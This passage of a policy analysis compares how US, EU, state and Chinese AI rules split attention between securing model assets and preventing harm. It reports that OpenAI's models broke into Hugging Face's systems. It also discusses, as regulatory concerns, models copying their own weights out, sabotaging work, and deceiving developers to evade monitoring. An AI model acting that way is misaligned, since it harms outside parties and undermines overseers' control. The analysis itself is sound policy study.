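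| Defend civilian agencies, and get security tools to local authorities, hospitals, banks and utilities | 130 | 17% | Government and infrastructure systems |
| Set up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws | 86 | 11% | Anyone who uses the software |
| Look for grant money and hire cybersecurity specialists | 79 | 10% | Computer systems generally |
| Name the officials responsible for section 3 | 83 | 11% | Nothing by itself |
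| Measure models' cyber abilities in secret tests | 82 | 11% | Systems that a model could attack |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | 90 | 12% | Mainly critical infrastructure |
| Keep developers' models and secrets safe during that access | 13 | 2% | AI assets |
| Rule out compulsory licensing | 34 | 4% | Developers' freedom to release models |
| Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | 83 | 11% | Victims of computer crime |

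About 83% of the operative text in US presidential orders and plans deals with protecting people and their systems (the bottom row of the two-question table), and about 2% deals with protecting AI assets.

The 83% includes text about protecting the Pentagon's computers. A government department that suffers an AI-assisted attack counts as a third party because it neither developed nor owns the model the attacker used. The figure would be much lower if harm prevention meant only protecting ordinary people. The clause on getting security tools to hospitals, banks and local utilities (33 words) and the section on prosecutions (83 words) together make up 15% of the text.

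It is much harder to tell whose loss the order is meant to prevent, because most of the text presents the same difficulty as the passage on rural hospitals. Few clauses give their own reason. Among those that do, the clause on civilian agencies refers to "our Nation's vital functions", and the clause on early access for selected partners refers to innovation and the security of critical infrastructure. A coder who counts only such reasons would put most of the order under "no reason given", while one who applies the purposes in section 1 to everything after it would put nearly all of the order in the column for the nation's advantage.

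### Thirteen words on protecting models

Section 1 of the order lists only three policies, and one is protecting intellectual property from adversaries. Someone who read only that list would expect much of the order to be about theft.

Only 13 operative words, shown in the table, directly protect developers' models. They apply when a company gives the government access to a model before release, and they make that access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. This guards against leaks by officials or contractors, but not against a foreign intelligence service breaking into the developer's own data centre. No clause requires a developer to secure its weights, sets a standard for doing so, or directs an agency to help.

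Even counting the whole section on prosecutions as asset security would raise the total to only 13%. The section could count because it covers anyone who uses AI to break into "any public or private information technology system", which would include an AI company's servers.

Although the order has "security" in its title, it contains almost nothing on guarding models. It never uses the words "weights", "safety" or "alignment". It also has no provisions on discrimination, privacy or workers, each of which had its own section or principle in 2023.

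Testing under Executive Order 14409 is also narrower than under Executive Order 14110. The earlier order listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evasion of human control as examples of what made a model dangerous. Under the later order, a model counts as a "covered frontier model" only because of its cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

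Tests of ability also don't measure what a model will do without instructions, which is the most important question for alignment. In July 2026, a month after Trump signed the order, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. A good benchmark might have shown beforehand that the models could do this, but not whether they would try. The order's section on prosecutions doesn't fit the case well either, because it targets people who use AI to break in. It is much less clear whom to prosecute when a developer's agents break in during a test that nobody intended as an attack.

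The order still reduces the damage that a misaligned AI model could do to outside computers. A hospital that has patched its software is harder to break into, whether the intruder is a criminal using a chatbot or an AI agent pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The order leaves the task of making models behave better to others.

### The unpublished review framework

Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners would use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before attackers gained similar abilities.

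Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington on August 4 to review a draft of the White House's framework for testing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies that might take part. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by September 10.

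Because of this secrecy, the public cannot tell whether the framework contains special terms for open-weight models. The order defines covered models by cyber ability alone, so an open-weight model could qualify. But the procedure gives access in stages, first to the government, then to trusted partners and then to everybody else. This suits closed models better, because their developers can stop or add filters at any stage, which is impossible once the weights are online. The order also rules out any compulsory permit for release, distribution or "publication". On its face, it therefore lets a developer post the weights of a highly capable hacking model without showing the model to the government first.

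Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Lawyers had raised the same problem when the order came out. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classifying the benchmarks could let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public or consulting anyone. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a substantial process for reviewing models before release.

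These criticisms raise the suspicion that the framework works as a licensing system whose rules are not public. That would require companies to lose something by refusing, and there is some evidence that they could. In June, the government's export-control directive in effect took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials on their security. Other companies know this when they decide whether to volunteer their next models. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

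The administration says that approving AI models is not its role. The order expressly states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and Daily and colleagues cite a social media post in which the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

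The administration has the better legal argument, since a company that declines to take part breaks no rule in the order. The critics' point is about practice, which is difficult to test while the framework stays secret. Outsiders would need to see the terms and then compare how the government treats companies that join and companies that refuse. They also cannot tell how much of the framework protects companies' models and how much protects the public, so it goes under "reason secret" in the two-question test.

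### The accord and the new name

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed further voluntary commitments at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe them as AI safety practices. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that the commitments include independent audits and "robust internal controls", and concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation for the major developers.

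This accord deals more directly with AI safety than the June order does. Its audits and internal controls apply to how companies develop and run their models, while most of the June order is about the computers that models might attack. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists protections against "unintended system access" among the accord's promises, which could mean keeping AI agents out of other people's computers (harm prevention) or keeping intruders out of the developers' own (asset security). The newspaper also reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

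On the same day, Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal government usage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser has 60 days to draft a legal definition.

The name change protects neither models nor people, but it will make policy harder to measure by counting words. Searches for "artificial intelligence" will miss new federal documents. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than humans, so software that searches for discussion of extreme risks may mistakenly flag a memo about office chatbots.

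The administration has changed its vocabulary more than its priorities. Its new policy website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, still describes a race that the country intends to win. It also repeats the action plan's claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, nearly word for word but with "SI" in place of "AI".

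## Whom do export controls and rules against copying models protect?

The White House's documents mostly rely on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. Export controls are legally binding, and violating them can lead to fines or prison. These controls also deal with AI assets more directly than the presidential orders do, because they determine who abroad may have advanced chips and, under a January 2025 rule, model weights.

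Supporters of export controls and rules against copying models say these measures keep dangerous AI abilities away from people who would use them without safeguards. Critics say they protect America's lead in AI and its companies' profits, and do nothing for people harmed by AI in the United States. The official reasons partly support both views, so it helps to look at what the rules restrict and what they allow.

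### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology whose export may need a licence. An exporter looks up its product, then checks the destination, the customer and the intended use. If it needs a licence and no exception applies, it sends the bureau an application. The bureau reviews applications under published policies, such as a "presumption of denial", under which it refuses an application unless the applicant can show a good reason to approve it.

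The rules still apply to a product after it leaves the United States. A company in Singapore that resells a controlled chip to China may need an American licence, and so may a foreign factory whose products depend on American technology. The bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and people that exporters often need a licence to supply.

Chips are the easiest AI asset to control because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones, but smugglers still get them through. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3 that he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

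A Chinese developer can also rent time on chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia. The chips never enter China, so a rule about shipping them there doesn't stop the developer from using them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says the risk of diversion is even greater for model weights than for chips, because thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

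### The January 2025 control on weights

The bureau published the framework in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework added a licence requirement for the weights of closed models (those whose weights are unpublished) trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110 had used the same number as its default reporting threshold. The bureau judged computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they became available. It left out models trained with less computation because similar ones were already available from foreign sources.

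Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could hold the weights in most of the world without a licence if they took certain security measures. This exception did not cover China, Macau or other places under American arms restrictions. Licence applications for most other recipients faced a presumption of denial. The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

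The bureau exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, since a thief could download the better model instead. If somebody published the weights of a model as capable as a typical closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would rise to that level, and closed models trained with less would no longer need a licence.

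Foreign customers could also keep using the most capable models through apps and APIs. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, so a company in Brazil could build a product on an American model without having a copy of its weights.

The framework controlled chips as well, and limited how much computing power most countries could import. It measured this in "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The basic limit for a country was 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s:

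790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Data-centre companies that passed a security review could install more computing power, up to a total processing performance of about 5.06 billion per company in each country by 2027, or roughly 320,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these higher limits to keep the data centres about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need.

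The bureau justified the framework by warning that advanced AI could help foreign militaries, make it easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also cited a 2018 statute that treats American leadership in technology as part of national security. It argued that having a model's weights makes its safeguards "easier to remove", and that a terrorist group with a stolen copy could keep the model's abilities permanently. The control therefore belongs in both top cells of the two-question table. The bureau's reasons about harm are more specific than those in most of the presidential documents.

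### What replaced the framework

In May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements would have applied, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would hold back American innovation and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. These reasons concern American leadership, which the Biden administration had also cited to justify the rule.

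That left weights under older, more general export rules, such as the restrictions on supplying companies on the Entity List. The government can also act against particular models, as it did with its secret directive to Anthropic in June 2026. The directive cut off foreign users, whereas the framework had let them keep using closed models through APIs.

The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, to keep China from using them to modernise its military, design weapons and monitor its citizens. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is newer than the H100. It began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming denial, on conditions that include enough supply for American customers and independent testing in the United States. When President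 Trump announced the change a month earlier, he said the government would receive 25% of the sales.

The payment and the guarantee of supply make sense only as protection for American revenue and American customers, because neither makes a chip less useful for surveillance or weapons design.

### The bills in Congress

Many members of Congress want tighter rules. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in November lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip bills. The push followed allegations about Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. The table covers three of these bills and two others that deal with AI assets.

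| Bill | What it would do | Main concern | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check whether exported chips have gone somewhere illegal | Smuggling to China | A House committee passed it in March 2026; under negotiation for the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips | Military use by rivals | Added to the defence bill in July 2026; chipmakers want it removed or weakened |
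| Remote Access Security Act | Help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips abroad | Evasion of chip controls | The House passed it in January 2026; lawmakers were still pressing for it in November |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority before chipmakers export to China and some other countries | American supply and market lead | Congress left it out of the final defence act in December 2025 |
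| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Have the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft | Theft by foreign states | Introduced in the House in June 2025; not among the four bills Reuters named |

The fourth bill in the Reuters story, the Match Act, would pressure allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment destined for China.

The annual defence bill is the most likely way for any of these measures to become law, because Congress nearly always passes it. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), Nvidia and AMD both lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the export provisions, including the AI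 Overwatch Act.

The Chip Security Act shows how hard it is to turn a broad aim into a working check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the House committee's version, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting chips "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Commerce could choose on-site audits or chips that send signals revealing their location, among other options. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so a smuggler could move the chips before the inspectors arrive. Commerce could fix this by ordering unannounced inspections, but the quoted text doesn't require them.

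The chip industry's trade group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's staff had told him they could track the chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had already deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. That makes it harder to argue that no useful monitoring is possible.

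Both sides of this dispute appeal to national advantage. Huang told the Senate that "America must win the global AI competition", and that the country does best when the world builds AI on American technology. The committee titled the hearing "Protecting America's AI Advantage". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes opening remarks in which the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both described the matter as a danger to national security. They disagree with Huang about how well Nvidia has protected the country, but nobody in those remarks mentions patients, workers or victims of fraud.

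### Distillation

A control on weights does not stop distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek distilling its models. In 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models too. It alleged that they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed, so a developer has to look for patterns across accounts.

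In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that observers rated close to the best public models from earlier that year. Six days later, as Stout recounts, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. He also accused Moonshot of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that releasing a model openly does not excuse taking American intellectual property to build it, and raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding offenders to the Entity List.

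These tools would do little to restrict a model that is already public. Stout points out that the Entity List restricts exports to a company but doesn't prevent an American from downloading that company's model. Export regulations generally don't cover published software. A ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions. The four chip bills in the Reuters story would not make distillation illegal, though tighter limits on chips could make it harder to train a copy.

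Bessent called the worst cases intellectual property theft, but intellectual property law fits distillation poorly. In the United States, copyright generally requires a human author, and a chatbot's answers may not have one. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, but AI companies sell answers to anyone who pays. They have a better case under contract or fraud law when a rival breaks their terms of service or opens accounts under false names. A broad legal rule against learning from someone else's output could also hurt AI companies, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission.

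The national security argument is stronger. If a laboratory can acquire some of a model's abilities by distillation, it needs fewer chips to catch up, which weakens controls on chips. But the January 2025 framework expressly left API access open, which is what distillation uses. The Biden administration had decided that letting foreigners use American models was worth the risk, as long as the weights stayed in secure places.

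Safety arguments against copying models depend on what the copy can do and who can get it. They are strongest when the copier publishes the weights, as Moonshot did, because anyone can then try to remove the safeguards. But an equally capable open-weight model would be just as dangerous if its developer were American or had not copied another model. A penalty that applies only to foreign copiers therefore protects the company whose model they copied more than it protects the victims of misuse.

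Stout would leave most of the work of stopping distillation to developers, who can see suspicious payments, accounts and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. He warns that restricting open models would protect American companies from the consequences of their own weak security. But these companies already have a strong commercial reason to stop distillation, so the risk that they would stop trying seems limited. The risk is more serious if they come to rely on sanctions, which cannot recall a published model.

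### What the rules restrict and what they let through

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the fullest case for the supporters' view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare AI chips to uranium, which governments track because of what people can make from it. They want governments to know where advanced chips are and to protect weights, mainly to protect the people who would be harmed if terrorists or small pariah states used AI to build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure.

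But their strategy treats rival superpowers separately from terrorists. It relies on the threat that other states will sabotage any AI project they consider dangerous to restrain a superpower. Most American chip controls focus on China, so the argument about terrorists supports them only indirectly, for instance if chips or models might pass from China to someone more reckless. The direct argument for controls on China is mainly about military power, but also about domestic surveillance. Preventing that surveillance would protect third parties, though mostly Chinese citizens.

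Some details of the January 2025 framework make sense only as measures against misuse. The clearest example is the exemption for closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model. The theft of such a model could still cost its developer money, but it would give a terrorist nothing better than what was already freely available. If the bureau had mainly wanted to protect developers' property, it would have had no reason to exempt these models.

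The GAIN AI Act, by contrast, would help American companies get chips by putting them ahead of foreign buyers. It would not check what they do with the chips, so a reckless American buyer would get priority over a careful foreign one.

Other features of the rule fit both views. Keeping foreign data centres about a year behind would preserve an American lead, and the Bureau of Industry and Security also argued that the delay would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. Leaving API access open brings revenue to American companies and also keeps the model behind filters the developer controls. The rule's wording doesn't show which purpose mattered more to the officials who wrote it.

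Critics are right that export controls don't address most domestic harm. Under the January 2025 framework, a developer that kept its model's weights in Texas had no new duty to guard them, and an American criminal could use the model as before. Tighter limits on sales to China also wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. But export laws are meant to cover exports, and the government has other laws for crimes at home. The gap counts against export controls as a general safety policy, but it doesn't prove that the people who wrote them were indifferent to harm.

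Stout concludes that export controls can at best delay a rival's progress. He cites a study of a 2007 American rule, which found that controls reduced China's imports of the targeted goods at first, but also led Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents in the same technologies. A delay is valuable in itself to a company or country trying to stay ahead, but it helps the potential victims of misuse only if somebody uses the time to build better safeguards, which the framework did not require developers to do.

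## How do other governments and US states divide their attention?

The European Union (EU), California and New York each regulate both the security of model weights and the safety of models in a single law. In these laws, protecting weights is one of several measures against severe harm, included because people might misuse a stolen model. China's rules focus on the content that AI services show to the public.

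### The EU's duties on the most capable models

The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and separately regulates general-purpose models. Its strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not mention Europe's competitive position in AI.

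Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. All four duties are binding, but only the cybersecurity duty concerns asset security.

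The article gives no reason for the cybersecurity duty. The reason is in the European Commission's *Recital 115*, one of the numbered, non-binding paragraphs that explain the law's aims. It connects cybersecurity with systemic risks from malicious use or attacks. It lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, people getting around safety measures, and model theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. It does not mention the developer's investment. The duty therefore belongs in the top right cell of the two-question table, where a rule protects an AI asset to prevent harm to third parties. A coder who followed AGORA's practice of reading only operative text would have had to record "no reason given".

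Article 55 also protects developers by requiring officials to keep the information they collect, including trade secrets, confidential. This requirement resembles the 13 words in Executive Order 14409 that cover models during government testing, and it belongs in the top left cell.

Recitals can also make a law look broader than it is. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, a study of government and company policies, found 23 broad categories of risk in a line-by-line reading of the AI Act and the EU's data protection law. Only seven remained when the study counted just the categories for which the AI Act imposes mandatory requirements. The smaller count covers the act's banned and high-risk uses, so it is of little use for judging the duties on general-purpose models, but it shows that a law can mention many more risks than it imposes obligations for.

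### Security and safety in the EU code

"Adequate" cybersecurity is a vague standard, so the European Commission published a code of practice with more detail in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". CSET called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

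Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's options. By contrast, the White House's testing framework is voluntary and isn't backed by a binding duty.

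The chapter contains ten commitments, which are available in full in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy. Signatories must identify and analyse the systemic risks of each model, then decide whether those risks are acceptable before going ahead with its development, release or use. Four risks always need assessment:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
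- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The code treats weak protection against model theft as one of many possible sources of risk, alongside misalignment with human intent, lack of human oversight and a model's ability to copy itself. Theft is not one of the four harms the code lists, but it is included because it makes one of them more likely.

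The code treats safety measures (Commitment 5) quite differently from security measures (Commitment 6). For safety, it requires measures that are "appropriate" and hold up when people try to defeat them. It gives eight examples, including filtering training data, blocking dangerous requests, training a model to refuse them, and releasing a model to a few vetted users first. Developers can choose among these or use other measures.

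An appendix sets out 25 security objectives, each with a specific measure. Companies must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt stored copies, and check at least every six months who has access. They must restrict entry to data centres and run background checks on staff who could reach the weights. A company can replace any measure, but only with one that achieves the same objective.

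One of the measures is to limit how fast data can leave through any interface with access to the weights. If a model takes up two terabytes and the interface allows one megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice:

2,000,000 megabytes / 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

Counting provisions is a poor guide to the code's priorities. These two commitments list 25 measures for asset security and eight examples for safety, but only one in ten of the code's commitments is about security. For security, the code could draw on decades of established practice, such as encrypting files and vetting staff, while nobody has a comparable checklist for making a model safe. The code also puts much of its detail on safety elsewhere, in its rules for testing. These suggest giving evaluators at least 20 business days for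 most risks and usually require independent outside testers as well as the company's own.

The security appendix's section on insiders also covers AI models that copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage its work. The remedy is to run these models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The same commitment therefore protects people from the model as well as protecting the model itself.

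The code lets companies choose which attackers to defend against, but they must include insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. Its glossary describes a well-equipped attacker with several months and up to €1 million to spend on one operation, far less than a major intelligence service can spend. Companies decide whether to count such services among "other expected threat actors", so the code's minimum falls short of what a government worried mainly about foreign spies would want.

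Commitment 6 also has an exemption much like the one in the January 2025 export framework. A model needs no security measures if anyone can already download a more capable one, though the safety measures still apply. Since the release of Kimi K3, this exemption could cover quite a few closed models. As with the American rule, it suggests that the aim is not to protect developers' property.

Under the code, open-weight developers no longer have to protect a model's weights once they publish them, but they still have to reduce systemic risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that monitoring misuse after such a release is difficult, so the code emphasizes safeguards and documentation before release more. The code lists keeping the weights secret at first as one of its eight examples of safety measures, regardless of how this affects the developer's profits.

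### The delay to the EU's high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties on high-risk uses cover AI in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, where a mistake can deprive someone of a job or a loan. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists August 2, 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

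The EU left the duties on general-purpose models in place. The Commission can therefore act against a developer that fails to protect its model weights or test for bioweapons risk, but for 16 months the AI Act's high-risk rules will not protect a job applicant rejected by a faulty system. Other laws, including the EU's data protection law, may still help the applicant.

This changed the balance of the rules in force, but it is poor evidence that asset security displaced harm prevention. The remaining duties include all those on systemic risk, and cybersecurity is only a quarter of Article 55. The same amendment also added a protection for individuals by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026.

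### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk.

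The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. These thresholds exclude an attack that injured 40 people and caused $900 million in property damage, and the definition does not cover discrimination or bad medical advice to individual users.

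The framework must cover ten subjects. The seventh is how the company secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Most of the rest concern dangerous abilities, outside assessment, incident response and internal management. The tenth covers risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, a concern close to alignment.

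Like Executive Order 14110, SB 53 sets no minimum standard of security. But it goes further than the order by requiring a company to follow its own framework and banning materially false statements about compliance, with civil penalties for violations. A company can still reduce its exposure to these penalties by committing to little in its framework.

The law's findings explain its purpose by citing AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and they repeatedly refer to public safety and transparency. They also praise California's lead in AI, but do not give it as a reason for guarding weights. A framework is by definition meant to manage catastrophic risk, so the clause on weights belongs in the top right cell.

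A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies an unreleased model in March, and the developer finds out in April. Nobody has been hurt, so this clause does not require the developer to report the theft. In September, criminals use a copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer now has to report the theft if it discovers the connection between the theft and the death.

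Unlike the theft of model weights, a model's deception of its developer can be reportable before anyone gets hurt. The model must have deceived the developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. California may therefore hear about some alignment failures earlier than it hears about stolen weights, whereas a legislature that prioritized protecting assets would be expected to do the reverse. This is a strange choice even for a public safety law, because a warning would help most in the months after a theft.

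The bar for reporting other incidents is also high. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody died, and there is no sign that the break-in caused a billion dollars in damage. Under SB 53, it would probably be reportable only if the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

SB 53 protects one kind of asset for the owner's sake, trade secrets. Developers can redact them from the documents they publish, provided they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They can also redact details to protect public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. These exceptions limit public disclosure, which is the law's main tool. Some redactions are necessary, but outsiders will find it hard to tell when a developer has removed something merely because it was convenient.

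### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a separate approach but ended up close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

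The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the text of those amendments. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten subjects, including an identical clause on unreleased weights. It also copies the rule that theft is reportable only after death or injury.

Where New York differs from California, it is mostly stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the 72 hours begin when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, so the department might eventually demand more specific protection for model weights than California does.

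Penalties are modest for companies of this size, and bad publicity may matter more. According to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue threshold, the penalty for a first violation would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress overrode these two laws without replacing them, it would remove companies' duties to disclose how they guard their model weights and their duties on catastrophic harm.

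### China's rules on AI services

China regulates AI services mainly through rules for particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must file their algorithms and security assessments with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes the resulting system for generative AI as government licensing.

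A Chinese technical standard from 2024 adds detail on generative AI. English-language researchers disagree about whether to call it the "Basic Safety Requirements" or the "Basic Security Requirements", because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. Counts of the word "security" in translated Chinese documents therefore depend partly on how translators chose to render *anquan*.

The standard lists 31 risks in training data and generated content that companies must reduce, including gender discrimination and the promotion of ethnic hatred. Reducing these clearly protects third parties. Chinese rules are also meant to prevent harm to social order, and Chinese companies' policies ban content that subverts state power or undermines national unity. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* says that forcing companies to avoid some of these "risks" amounts to censorship.

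Chinese content rules are hard to classify with the two-question test. They don't protect weights, chips or trade secrets, so they can't go in the top row. But a rule against criticising the government protects the government's authority, often by restricting its critics. The least bad place for such a rule is the bottom left cell, for measures that serve the nation's advantage. Counting every Chinese content rule as harm prevention would make China look far more protective of individuals than it is.

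The standard gives less attention to asset security. It tells providers to separate the computers that train models from those that answer users, to prevent leaks and improper access. This makes it harder for an intruder who breaks into the public service to reach the training system.

Özcan and colleagues find that China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which apply to both open and closed models, deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. The measures do list the use of generative AI in sensitive services, such as automated control systems and medical information, as a risk. The AIR researchers compared the measures with the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu and found that both companies covered more than 90% of the risk categories, with gaps in unsafe autonomous operation and advice in heavily regulated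 fields.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

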